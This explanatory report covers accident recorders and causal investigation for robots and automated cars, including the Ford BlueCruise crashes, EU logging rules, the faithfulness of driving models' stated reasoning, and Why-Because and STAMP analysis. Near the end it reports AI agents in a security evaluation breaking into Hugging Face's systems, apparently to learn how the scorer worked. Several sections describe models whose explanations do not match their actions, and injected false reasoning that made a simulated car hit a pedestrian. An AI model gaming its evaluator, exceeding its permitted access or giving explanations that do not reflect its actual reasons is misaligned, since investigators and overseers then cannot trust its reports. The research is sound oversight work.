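Compressed to 2 megabits per second for each camera, a full day of video takes 43 gigabytes. Adding the robot's decisions and the joint data recorded at the high rate brings the total to about 49 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. However, filming a private home all day invades the privacy of the people who live there, and compression discards detail that the robot's software may have used.

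The robot could instead hold the last minute of full-rate images in temporary memory, about 1.1 gigabytes, and save it permanently when something goes wrong. This works well for a hard collision, but a gentle bump might not trigger the save, and a failure to recognise a person on the floor would not trigger it. A sensible design would therefore record continuously at modest quality and also save the full-rate images when an event triggers it to.

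### Recording a learned controller

An investigator who wants to replay a learned controller's decision needs the version of the network that made it, because an updated network may score the same image differently. The draft standard has an optional field for the robot's version number, but the example it gives is the version of the robot model. The standard has no field for the network's version, although makers can add their own fields.

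The version field is in the single metadata record, which describes only the robot's current state and so doesn't show what it was running before an update. A better recorder would store a cryptographic fingerprint of the network file every time the robot loads one. Investigators could then check whether the maker had given them the right file, provided the maker had kept a copy.

If a robot keeps learning in the flat, its neural network changes and the company no longer has a copy of it, so the recorder has to save the network itself. A network of 50 million four-byte numbers takes up 200 megabytes, which is small enough to save every night. The recorder would still miss changes between copies unless it also stored the data the robot learned from.

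The recorder must also store the exact inputs the network received. If the network analysed a sharp image but the recorder saved a compressed one, a score close to the threshold can fall on the other side of it when an investigator reruns the network. Some controllers, such as Uber's software in the Tempe crash, also use what they detected in earlier frames, so an investigator cannot reproduce their predictions from a single image. An investigator would also need the settings of the software around the network, including the threshold.

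Recording the score as well as the image lets investigators check the replay. If the replay produces 0.3, matching the score in the log, they probably have the right network and inputs. If it produces 0.6, something is missing or different, and they should not draw conclusions from the replay until they find out what.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped car at 72.4 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The recorders registered no braking or evasive steering before either impact. The NTSB's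 *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines both crashes and what the cars' recorders captured.

| Recorder or data program | What Ford designed it to capture | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for 5 seconds before impact | Recorded the crash | Recorded the crash |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze for 5 seconds before impact, and one picture of the driver | Recorded the crash | Recorded the crash |
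| BlueCruise module | Detected vehicles, warnings and braking for 2 seconds before impact, and images of the road | Recorded nothing | Recorded the crash |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Speed and BlueCruise status once a second on approved highways | Ended about 5.5 minutes before the crash | Nothing from that trip |
| Driver-alert data sent to Ford | Changes in gaze and alert status | Ended 6 seconds before the crash | Ended 23 seconds before the crash |

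Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have kept the BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car from storing its data. Police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had power, but this does not prove that the module had power at the moment of impact. The NTSB could not determine why the module failed to store the data. Without that data, nobody knows whether the car's sensors detected the Honda before the crash.

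The Philadelphia module lacked much of the data needed to explain the crash. Two seconds before impact, it recorded a moving vehicle about 71 metres ahead. It then recorded no vehicle for about a second, and registered a stationary one, 15 metres away, only 0.4 seconds before impact. The recorded confidence in that detection was 0, and automatic braking required 5. A Hyundai that had swerved around the stopped cars shortly before may have hidden them from the Ford's sensors until it moved aside, but two seconds of data were too few to settle this. The module's road images measured only 120 by 160 pixels, so an engineer could hardly have used them for a faithful replay, even with the exact software version, which the NTSB gives for both cars.

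According to the driver-monitoring data, in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash the driver glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each, and otherwise looked at the central screen. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. The software had also classified him as attentive, because each glance at the road reset its timer.

In Philadelphia, the software logged high confidence that the driver was attentive and recorded that she was looking at the road. But the module's only picture showed a dark object in her hand. When NTSB investigators had a test driver in the same model of car look at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. Without the picture, investigators would have had much less reason to doubt the log. A recorder should therefore store some of the raw input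 as well as the software's interpretation of it.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Its data programs did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off, so the company had no automatic way to learn of crashes it was legally required to report to NHTSA. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 incidents with partial automation and Tesla 2,439, about 85% of the US total. Tesla had learned of most of its incidents through data its cars transmitted, which probably explains much of the gap.

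Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data. Without it, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford had recorded this data voluntarily. Part 563 does not require cars to have an event data recorder. Nearly all new cars have one, but the rule does not require it to record data on partial automation. Extending the recording to 20 seconds does not add such a requirement. The NTSB had asked for this data since 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA planned a first step towards a rule but dropped the plan in 2025.

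In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of any crash that the manufacturer must report (H-26-2). It also called for a requirement to record at least whether the automation was available and engaged, whether the car refused to activate it, what alerts the driver received, and any faults in the automation and related safety systems (H-26-3). H-26-4 concerns better driver monitoring. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines (H-26-1) and asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and BlueCruise (H-26-5 and H-26-6). NHTSA can decline the recommendations made to it, as its response to those of 2017 shows.

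The data required by H-26-3 would have shown whether BlueCruise was on. But its minimum list does not include what the sensors detected or any images, which investigators lacked in San Antonio and relied on in Philadelphia. NHTSA would have to require more than the minimum for recorders to store them.

### What European law requires

The European Union already has stricter recording rules for cars. According to the NTSB, new models since July 2022 and all new passenger cars since July 2024 have had to record the state of their accident-avoidance systems, which in effect covers partial automation. The technical rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also require the recorder to log any sensor or system failure, so an investigator can tell a broken sensor from a working one that detected nothing.

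Robots mostly come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Machines must log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after they go on sale, and the log must be kept for five years after the upload. They must also collect evidence of any change to their software, whether authorised or not. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", makers must enable the recording of data on the software's safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for one year. This requirement clearly covers a care robot that keeps learning in its user's home, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose network stops learning before delivery.

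On paper, these duties fill two gaps in the draft robot standard by making some decision data compulsory and preserving the history of software versions. But the regulation does not specify how often a robot must record or whether it must keep images. The logs also serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation, which is a narrower purpose than finding the cause of an accident such as a woman's fall.

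Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act does not prescribe a sampling rate or a list of sensors for robots. Companies that supply or use these systems must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Many robots are not covered because the Act does not class their AI as high-risk. A surgical robot's AI would usually count as high-risk if it performs a safety function and the robot needs outside certification as a medical device.

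These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A care robot sold in the EU in December 2026 still comes under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which does not require it to log its decisions.

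## Whether a robot can explain why it acted

Suppose a care robot logs its decisions, although no law yet requires this. At 14:03:07 it logs "carry on", and a moment later it runs into a woman lying on the floor, half under a blanket. Her daughter asks why the robot carried on. The daughter could get four kinds of answer, which are easy to confuse because each fits into one plain sentence.

Suppose a robot hits a woman and her daughter asks why. The answer "The robot detected no person and kept moving at 0.8 metres per second" is a description of what happened, taken from the log. An explanation gives the cause of the action. Here, the network gave the mother a score of 0.3 for "person", and the software stops the robot only at 0.5 or above. A justification gives reasons to think the action was right, for example that a lower threshold would have made the robot stop for every rug and cushion.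 A rationalisation is a plausible story made up afterwards, such as "the room was too dark", when the network would have given the same score in full daylight.

Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a robot's statement is an explanation or a rationalisation. For example, a robot that failed to detect a woman lying under a blanket might report, "The blanket hid her." That is a faithful explanation if the blanket lowered the detection network's score, but a rationalisation if the network gives everyone lying down about 0.3, with or without a blanket.

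The question "why?" is also ambiguous. It can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction that the survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "To bring her a drink" answers "what for?", which the survey considers particularly important for robots to answer, but an investigator mostly needs "how come?". Users want to know other things too, and *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) lists questions such as "Do you ever mistakenly misplace things?", which a robot could answer only from records of many days' work.

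### Answers from a rule-based robot's own trace

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The "Why Did You Do That?" Button*, worked on robots whose programs consist of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. While it runs, such a program can keep a trace, a list of the beliefs it gains, the goals it adopts and the plans it selects. A second program answers why-questions from the trace. For the care robot, it would work like this:

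1. Find the action "carry on" in the trace.
2. Find the plan that contained this action, "deliver drink".
3. Find the goal that triggered the plan and the beliefs that allowed it. The woman had asked for tea, and the robot believed that the path was clear.
4. Turn the result into ordinary language and leave out steps the listener does not need.

The daughter hears, "I carried on because your mother had asked for tea and I believed the path was clear." She can then ask why the robot believed the path was clear, and the program searches the trace for the source of that belief.

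*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses the same kind of program (BDI stands for belief, desire, intention). In one example, a robot mixes pancake ingredients by hand and explains that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. Someone who asks why it used its hands instead of a machine only needs to know that it has no mixer. In the study, people rate statements such as "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision". These ratings measure whether an explanation satisfies people, but a plausible explanation that didn't give the robot's real reasons would satisfy them too.

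The trace deserves more trust than the ratings because it contains the beliefs and plans that the program acted on. But it doesn't cover the learned part of the robot. The robot's belief that the path was clear came from its object detector, which reported no person. The trace can't explain that report because the detector is a neural network with no beliefs or plans to list.

Winfield and colleagues, citing Koeman and colleagues, suggest that a robot could answer such questions from their draft recorder. That would break the recorder's one-way rule, and the control system might then have to wait for a damaged record before it could answer the daughter. A separate device, such as a tablet, could instead answer the questions from a copy of the records and send nothing back to the robot. Or the robot could keep its own working log for conversation, without reading the recorder. Investigators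 would then have two records to compare.

### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the robot to act differently. The daughter learns more from "I would have stopped if she had not been under a blanket" than from "I would have stopped if the score had been 0.5", which is true but gives her little information. But an engineer has to check the blanket explanation, for instance by editing the blanket out of the image and running the network again.

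Several such statements can be true at the same time. The robot might also have stopped if its threshold had been 0.25, or if its training images had been better. Whoever chooses which statement to tell her also influences whether she focuses on the woman's blanket or the company's threshold.

Driving researchers have tried to make this choice systematic. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the things around a car by what would happen without them. In its example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked on the right. The green light is "active", meaning that its absence during the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. The pedestrian is "dormant", meaning that one physically possible move within half a second, such as stepping out, could make them active. The parked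 car is a "distractor", visible but irrelevant.

They tested 13 AI models, ten of them built for driving, with questions based on this scheme. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better paths when the researchers described a changed scene. So a model can correctly answer that the car would have stopped at a red light and still plan a path through it. However, the questions are about a recorded car's behaviour, so they test whether a model can identify causes on the road, not whether it can identify the causes of its own actions.

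Preparing the test also showed how hard it is to list causes reliably. A general AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the causal relations for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 drafts.

### Language models that narrate the log

In *REFLECT* (2023), Liu, Bahety and Song used a language model that had taken no part in a robot's actions to explain its failures. Their system summarizes the robot's images, sounds and joint data in writing at three levels: what the sensors picked up, the main events, and whether the robot achieved each subgoal. The language model looks for a failed subgoal and explains it from the events before it. The system can then use the explanation to plan a correction.

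For the care robot, the failed subgoal would be "reach the chair", and the events might be "blanket on floor", "no person detected" and "contact". A language model could well write that the robot missed the woman because a blanket covered her. The log records the blanket and the missed detection, but the model infers the causal link from its training text, which includes many descriptions of blankets hiding things. The inference is probably a good guess, but nobody has tested it.

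A later system, AHA (Duan and colleagues, 2024), learned from failures that the researchers created by disturbing successful demonstrations in simulation. The researchers knew the cause of each failure and could check the system's explanations against it, but after a real accident there is no known answer to check against. One advantage of this kind of narrator over a robot that explains itself is that anyone with the log can use a different narrator. If two narrators give different causes, the log probably does not contain enough information to decide between them.

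### Reasons produced before the movement

Some newer robots and cars use a vision-language-action model, a single learned system that takes in camera images and text and outputs movements. Several of these models produce written reasoning before the movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short account of what the car should do and why, and then generates a path for the next six seconds. A typical account from the Alpamayo family is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A care robot built this way might write "Path clear, continue to the chair with the tea" before it moves.

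The text may not explain why the robot chose its path, even though it is written before the path rather than invented afterwards. The part of Alpamayo-R1 that generates the path receives the images as well as the reasoning, so it could rely on the images and ignore the text. In other designs, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

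The training data gives another reason for doubt. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes. Human or automatic labellers picked the causes from the two seconds before the decision, and the automatic labeller was also given the next six seconds to identify what the driver had done. The reasons in the data are therefore an observer's account of someone else's driving, and a model that imitates them learns to give reasons an observer would find convincing.

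NVIDIA's results show that a model can give convincing reasons that don't match its actions. After the first training, another AI model graded the reasoning at 3.1 out of 5, and the reasoning agreed with the path in 62% of cases. When NVIDIA rewarded the model for good reasoning alone, the grade rose to 4.5 but agreement fell to 53%. Agreement reached 85% only when NVIDIA rewarded that too. These numbers come from a small version of the model. Outside researchers describe the Alpamayo-R1 that NVIDIA released as lacking this reward training, so the 85% may not apply to it.

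The reasoning a model gives can improve its driving even if it explains the model's actions poorly. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves decisions and "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached them. For the paper, an annotator compared the reasoning of two Alpamayo versions, from before and after reward training, on 200 samples. The later version often predicted better paths even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

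Foutter and colleagues also define what a consistent account requires. They check five pairs: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the path, and the justification and the path. Each pair scores 1 if its two parts fit together and 0 if they do not. The consistency of the whole account is the product

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

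so one mismatch brings it to 0. They prove that, with perfect checks, a faithful account always scores 1. The reverse does not hold, because a model can produce a perfectly consistent account while computing its path by a route that bypasses the text.

### Changing the stated reason

Researchers can test whether the text affects the path by changing only the text. For example, they can replace the reasoning "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear" and see whether the car still stops.

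Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models on recorded scenes. A model might react to any new wording, so they also reworded each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect:

extra effect = change in path after the edit − change in path after rewording

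The table gives average results in metres for the three models tested on 349 real driving events. For comparison, the last row gives the change in path when the cameras were blanked.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite it to give a different decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
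| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA, a research model, more than making it wrong, so the model seems to depend on having some text in that position but only weakly on what the text means. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another set of scenes. The meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's 2026 successor to R1, but even the strongest edit moved its path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

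Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. That may be too harsh for Alpamayo-1.5, since a car without cameras is an extreme comparison. The strongest edit to its reasoning moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres more than rewording did, which could be enough to determine whether it hits someone. It is more puzzling that the model drove much as before when its reasoning was deleted, yet a false reason could pull it off course. Perhaps the images usually determine the path by themselves, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts them.

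The researchers also compared each model's stated direction with where its path ended. AutoVLA went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes from the other set, even though edits to its reasoning hardly affected its path. The statement and the path could match because both follow from the same input, such as a navigation instruction to turn left. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would. The method may account for some of the mismatches. NVIDIA defines a "nudge" as a temporary shift after which the car returns to its position, so a car that nudged right as stated might still finish in the middle of its lane. But nudges cannot explain every mismatch if the model's stated directions include turns and lane changes.

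A simulator study of the same model had a more favourable result. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory inserted reasoning about a stopped car while Alpamayo-1.5 drove along an empty road. After 5.9 seconds, the model had driven 20 metres less than it did without the insertion. When the researchers reinserted the model's own reasoning by the same procedure, the predicted path did not change, so the procedure was not slowing the car.

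ORION's stated intentions had agreed with its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, but Nguyen and colleagues found that its reasoning influenced the driving without doing so through its meaning. They took a text that made ORION brake and shuffled the words into nonsense. The shuffled text shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.43 metres, almost exactly as much as the original had. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

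Alpamayo-1.5, in contrast, sometimes scored badly on agreement between its text and the car's movement because it was still generating instructions to slow down after the car had almost stopped. An investigator who relied only on this comparison would have trusted the wrong model.

The size of the Alpamayo effects is uncertain. The model was trained on real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues expect it to process simulated images less well and rely more on its text, so they treat their figures as upper limits. This probably explains much of the difference between their results and those of Manalu and colleagues, who used real footage.

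The effect of inserting false text also depended on what was visible to the car. When the researchers inserted "road is clear, accelerate" with a simulated pedestrian near the kerb, Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four. With a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect. Without the insertion, the model stopped every time.

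Experiments with robot arms fit this pattern. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tabletop tasks in which the picture alone does not show what the robot should do. Changing the robot's reasoning to name the wrong object lowered its success rate by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points. Text seems to influence the robot most when the images leave the right action unclear. A woman half hidden by a blanket may have made the images unclear in this way, so the care robot's "path clear" could have been a real cause of the collision.

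Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a robot's reasoning explains its action and how much harm a mistake in that reasoning can do. Reasoning that controls the action explains it better, but a mistake in it can cause a crash. If the action ignores the reasoning, the mistake does no harm, but the explanation is worth little. Reasoning that controls the action is better for an inquiry, though a passenger might reasonably prefer that it didn't.

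### Removing the object in the stated reason

Researchers test whether a robot's stated reason matches what it responded to in its surroundings by removing the thing the reason names. Editing the text of the reason does not show this. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car whose stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree blocking the road. If the tree is the reason, the car should stay in its lane once someone edits the tree out of the image.

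For 425 combinations of model and object, Manalu and colleagues removed the object cited in the model's reasoning, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They then ran the model again. The new reasoning never cited the missing object, which is encouraging, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

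Neither kind of edit reveals a cause missing from the model's explanation. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which driving models barely changed their plans when researchers badly corrupted the images but reacted strongly to altered information about the car's own speed. A car using such a model might report that it is slowing for a pedestrian when it is only continuing a slowdown that has already begun. Someone would have to change the speed data too to discover this, even though the explanation never mentions speed.

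Developers are trying to build models whose reasons pass these tests. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a critic that rewards consistent explanations. By their measure, this improved faithfulness by 4% over training that rewarded only agreement between reasoning and action, and made the model 1.6 times as responsive to edited scenes as a leading model. But because the critic scores consistency, it could also teach a model to give more consistent explanations that don't reflect why it acted.

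Another approach is to check a robot's movements against its plan at the moment of action. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the mismatch between a robot arm's written plan and what its movements achieve. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a system for robot arms that generates several possible movements, simulates their outcomes and selects one that fits the plan. Because the system uses the written plan to choose, the plan becomes one of the causes of the movement. A monitor that only raises an alarm when the plan and movement disagree does not ensure that the plan influenced the movement.

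### Hypothesis or testimony

Engineers can make a good case for recording the reasoning of learned controllers. A network may contain millions of numbers that nobody can read, while a sentence such as "path clear" at least suggests where to look and takes only a few dozen bytes to store. If the sentence is wrong, a replay may show that, and the investigators will have lost little time. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps a robot when it is reliable and shapes the action, and warns against treating it as "verbal decoration". Robots built on this principle would also give investigators more useful text.

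The argument against having a robot explain itself is that people will treat its explanation as testimony. The daughter cannot rerun the network to check it. A company that can rerun it will be tempted to stop investigating once it has an explanation that suits it, and "the blanket hid her" suits it better than "we never tested with people lying down". Even if such explanations do not shift blame much, as Lima's experiments suggest, they can end an inquiry early. A human witness may also give false reasons, but a lawyer can ask what else the witness was thinking about and compare the answer with what people usually do. Nobody has comparable experience of what a driving model usually leaves out of its explanations.

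Which side is right depends on whether someone outside the company can run the tests. If nobody can, the robot's explanation should not count as evidence of cause, however sensible it sounds.

Investigators of software agents already face this problem. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A log of actions might look much the same in either case, so the agents' written reasoning can add evidence about their purpose. METR's finding is still an inference, because the agents' words could be as loosely connected to their actions as ORION's were. METR had a lot of material,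 since about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The care robot leaves one sentence about one collision, but its investigators can replay that moment if the recorder kept enough data.

To make the replay possible, the recorder has to store the reasoning exactly as the robot generated it before moving, separately from anything it told the family later. The optional "reason" field in the draft recorder standard does not make this distinction. The recorder also has to store the random seed, a number that earlier robots did not need. Alpamayo's path generator starts from random values, which the computer derives from the seed, and refines them into a path, so the same images and text can lead to different paths. Researchers therefore fix the seed before they compare two runs. Without the seed from 14:03:07, an investigator would have to run the replay many times to tell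 whether a changed path came from the edited text or from chance.

With the seed, the images and the right version of the network, the investigator can replace "path clear" with "person on the floor, stop" and run the model again. If the robot stops, correct reasoning could have prevented the collision, and the investigator can then ask why the model wrote "path clear" when there was a woman in the picture. If the robot still drives, correct reasoning would not have saved the woman, and the investigator has to look for the cause in the images and the rest of the network.

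## How investigators establish the cause

A log puts events in order, but one event can follow another without depending on it. Winfield and colleagues continue their story of the woman on the floor, whom they call Rose, to the end of the investigation. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, and she would have slipped whether or not her robot was online. But the robot was losing its wireless connection at about the time she fell, so someone who had only the log might suspect that the failing robot made her fall. Ladkin and Loer, in *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, want accident reports to explain events and their order as well as list them. To do that, investigators need a way to tell which events depended on which.

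### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at Bielefeld University in Germany developed a method for this called Why-Because Analysis, and Winfield and colleagues propose it for robots. An investigation goes roughly like this:

1. The team gathers witness statements, recorder data, physical evidence and information about the setting.
2. It decides what the facts are. Witnesses can be wrong, so the team looks for physical evidence to support any cause that rests on their word.
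3. It lists the events that led to the outcome, including "unevents", things that should have happened but did not.
4. It agrees on the accident to explain and puts it at the top of a graph. There may be more than one.
5. It works downwards, asking why each thing happened and drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect.
6. It tests the arrows.

Sanders's *Why-Because Analysis* describes two tests. In the counterfactual test, the investigator asks whether the effect could still have happened without the supposed cause. If not, the cause was necessary. In the causal sufficiency test, the investigator asks whether the effect had to happen once all the listed causes were present. If not, the list is incomplete.

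Sanders illustrates the method with a graph of a railway collision that Ladkin (2005) also analyses in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*. On 2 December 1999, a commuter train near Sydney ran into the back of the Indian Pacific, a long-distance train that had been waiting at a signal. A signal had failed, and the signaller, who had no indicator board showing where the trains were, let the commuter train into the section because he believed it was clear. The driver also believed the line was clear and drove at up to 50 km/h when he should have used extreme caution. If the signaller had known where the Indian Pacific was, he would presumably not have let the other train in, so his mistaken belief passes the counterfactual test. It does not pass the sufficiency test by itself, because a driver moving slowly could have stopped in time.

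Testing causal links one at a time can also reveal what a summary has left out. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer found that the official "probable cause" of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago omitted a factor described in the body of the report. They show that the omission affected public discussion of the crash.

Listing the unevents takes more judgement than drawing the arrows, because an investigator could list any number of things that did not happen. "The robot did not raise the alarm" belongs on Rose's list because raising it was one of the robot's functions. "The robot did not tell an engineer that its connection was failing" belongs there only if somebody thinks it should have.

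### Rose's two accidents

The recorder in Rose's robot covered the previous 24 hours. In that time the robot repeatedly lost contact with the home hub, a device that links it to sensors around the flat, and its camera and navigation sensors seemed to be producing bad data. The log had no entry for the fall, but it showed that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with the connection. Rose probably did not understand these requests.

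Investigators also learned from the interviews that the cleaner had been wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex required, and that Rose had forgotten to put on her fall bracelet that day. From her condition, she seemed to have been too weak to make the robot hear her from more than two metres away.

The team put two accidents at the top of its graph, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Separating them prevents the common mistake of confusing their causes. The robot's faults did not cause the fall, and the robot would have failed to call for help no matter how Rose ended up on the floor.

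For the missing alarm, the investigators can apply the counterfactual test to each way help might have come. The last column below shows the results, based on the facts of the case.

| Route to an alarm | Why it failed | Would help have come if only this had been different? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hears Rose call | It was too far away, probably because it had no data on where she was | No, because it could not send the alarm without the hub |
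| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | No, for the same reason |
| Rose's bracelet signals a fall | She was not wearing it | No, because its signal also went through the hub |
| Sensors around the flat detect the fall | Their data could not reach the robot without the hub connection | Probably, because a working connection would also have let the alarm out |

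Strictly speaking, neither the damaged sensors nor the forgotten bracelet was a necessary cause of the missing alarm. Counterfactual tests have a known difficulty with such cases. When several failures are each enough to produce a result, removing any one of them changes nothing, so a careless investigator could clear them all. The graph reduces this problem because it includes intermediate steps. For example, the disinfectant may not be needed to explain why no alarm went out, but it may still be needed to explain why the robot's own sensors missed the fall.

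The result also supports the order in which Winfield and colleagues rank their recommendations. They put a backup connection over the mobile phone network first, then an automatic message to a maintenance engineer when the Wi-Fi fails, then a landline in the hub so that the bracelet no longer depends on the robot. More sensitive microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet and keeping disinfectant off the robot come after that. Without a connection, keeping the disinfectant off would not have helped that afternoon.

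The fictional team leaves some questions from the sufficiency test unanswered. The connection failed only intermittently. If it came back while Rose was still lying there, the sensors in the flat should have been able to report her then, so the team needs the exact times of each loss. It also needs to know whether she had a telephone within reach. Its claim about the disinfectant is still an inference, but the team could easily check it by wiping a second robot in the same way and comparing its readings before and after.

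Ladkin (2005) says in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* that different groups using the method should reach more or less the same conclusions, apart from differences in how they interpret the list of facts. That exception matters a good deal in Rose's case, because the team treats her reaching for the cupboard as an unwise decision and stops there. Another team might ask what she wanted from the cupboard and whether a robot that fetches drinks could have fetched it. Ladkin's research group, RVS, offers a formal proof procedure to check that a graph is correct and relatively complete, but most users skip it, and it would not reveal that the team had forgotten to ask what Rose wanted from the cupboard.

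### Layers of defence and loops of control

The psychologist James Reason pictured safety as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a training course or a regulation, and each has holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators using this model look beyond the people and machines at the scene to the managers and regulators whose decisions left gaps in the defences.

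Investigators of the accident in Rose's flat would ask who at the retirement complex had approved the cleaning instructions, whether anyone had compared them with the robot's manual, and whether any inspector ever looked at such robots. Winfield and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model to describe the hub, on which many of the defences relied.

Picturing defences as slices of cheese can mislead, because the slices look independent of one another. If four independent routes to an alarm each fail a tenth of the time, all four will fail together once in 10,000 occasions. But if every route goes through one hub, and the hub is down a tenth of the time, no alarm can get out on at least one occasion in ten. Someone who counted the four defences in Rose's flat would therefore have overestimated the protection they gave.

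Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains accidents in terms of control instead of barriers. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), people and machines control one another by giving instructions and receiving feedback. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Investigators apply the model using a procedure called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). They identify the hazard and the safety limits that should have prevented the harm, draw the network of control, and examine what each controller did, what information it had and why its actions made sense at the time. Then they look for weaknesses in the network as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.

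For Rose, one such limit might be that someone able to act must find out whenever the robot cannot monitor her. The robot gave Rose feedback about its connection, but she could not repair a network. The complex controlled how the cleaner treated the robot but received no feedback about the sensors. Perhaps nobody was in charge of the robot, the hub and the cleaning together. That would be a finding about the arrangement even if the robot's maker, the hub's installer and the cleaner had all met their contracts.

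CAST would also make the team examine what the robot's software treated as true. If the software interpreted missing data as "no fall", the robot could have carried on normally while Rose lay on the floor a room away. CAST has no equivalent of the counterfactual test, so it depends more on the analyst's judgement about which weaknesses contributed. A team could reasonably build the Why-Because graph first, then use Leveson's questions to find out what led to the factors in its lowest boxes.

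### When nothing has broken

The investigators in Rose's case found a failed connection and damaged sensors. When a robot uses a learned controller, investigators may find nothing broken. The care robot whose network gave a woman under a blanket a score of 0.3 had no loose wires or errors in its code.

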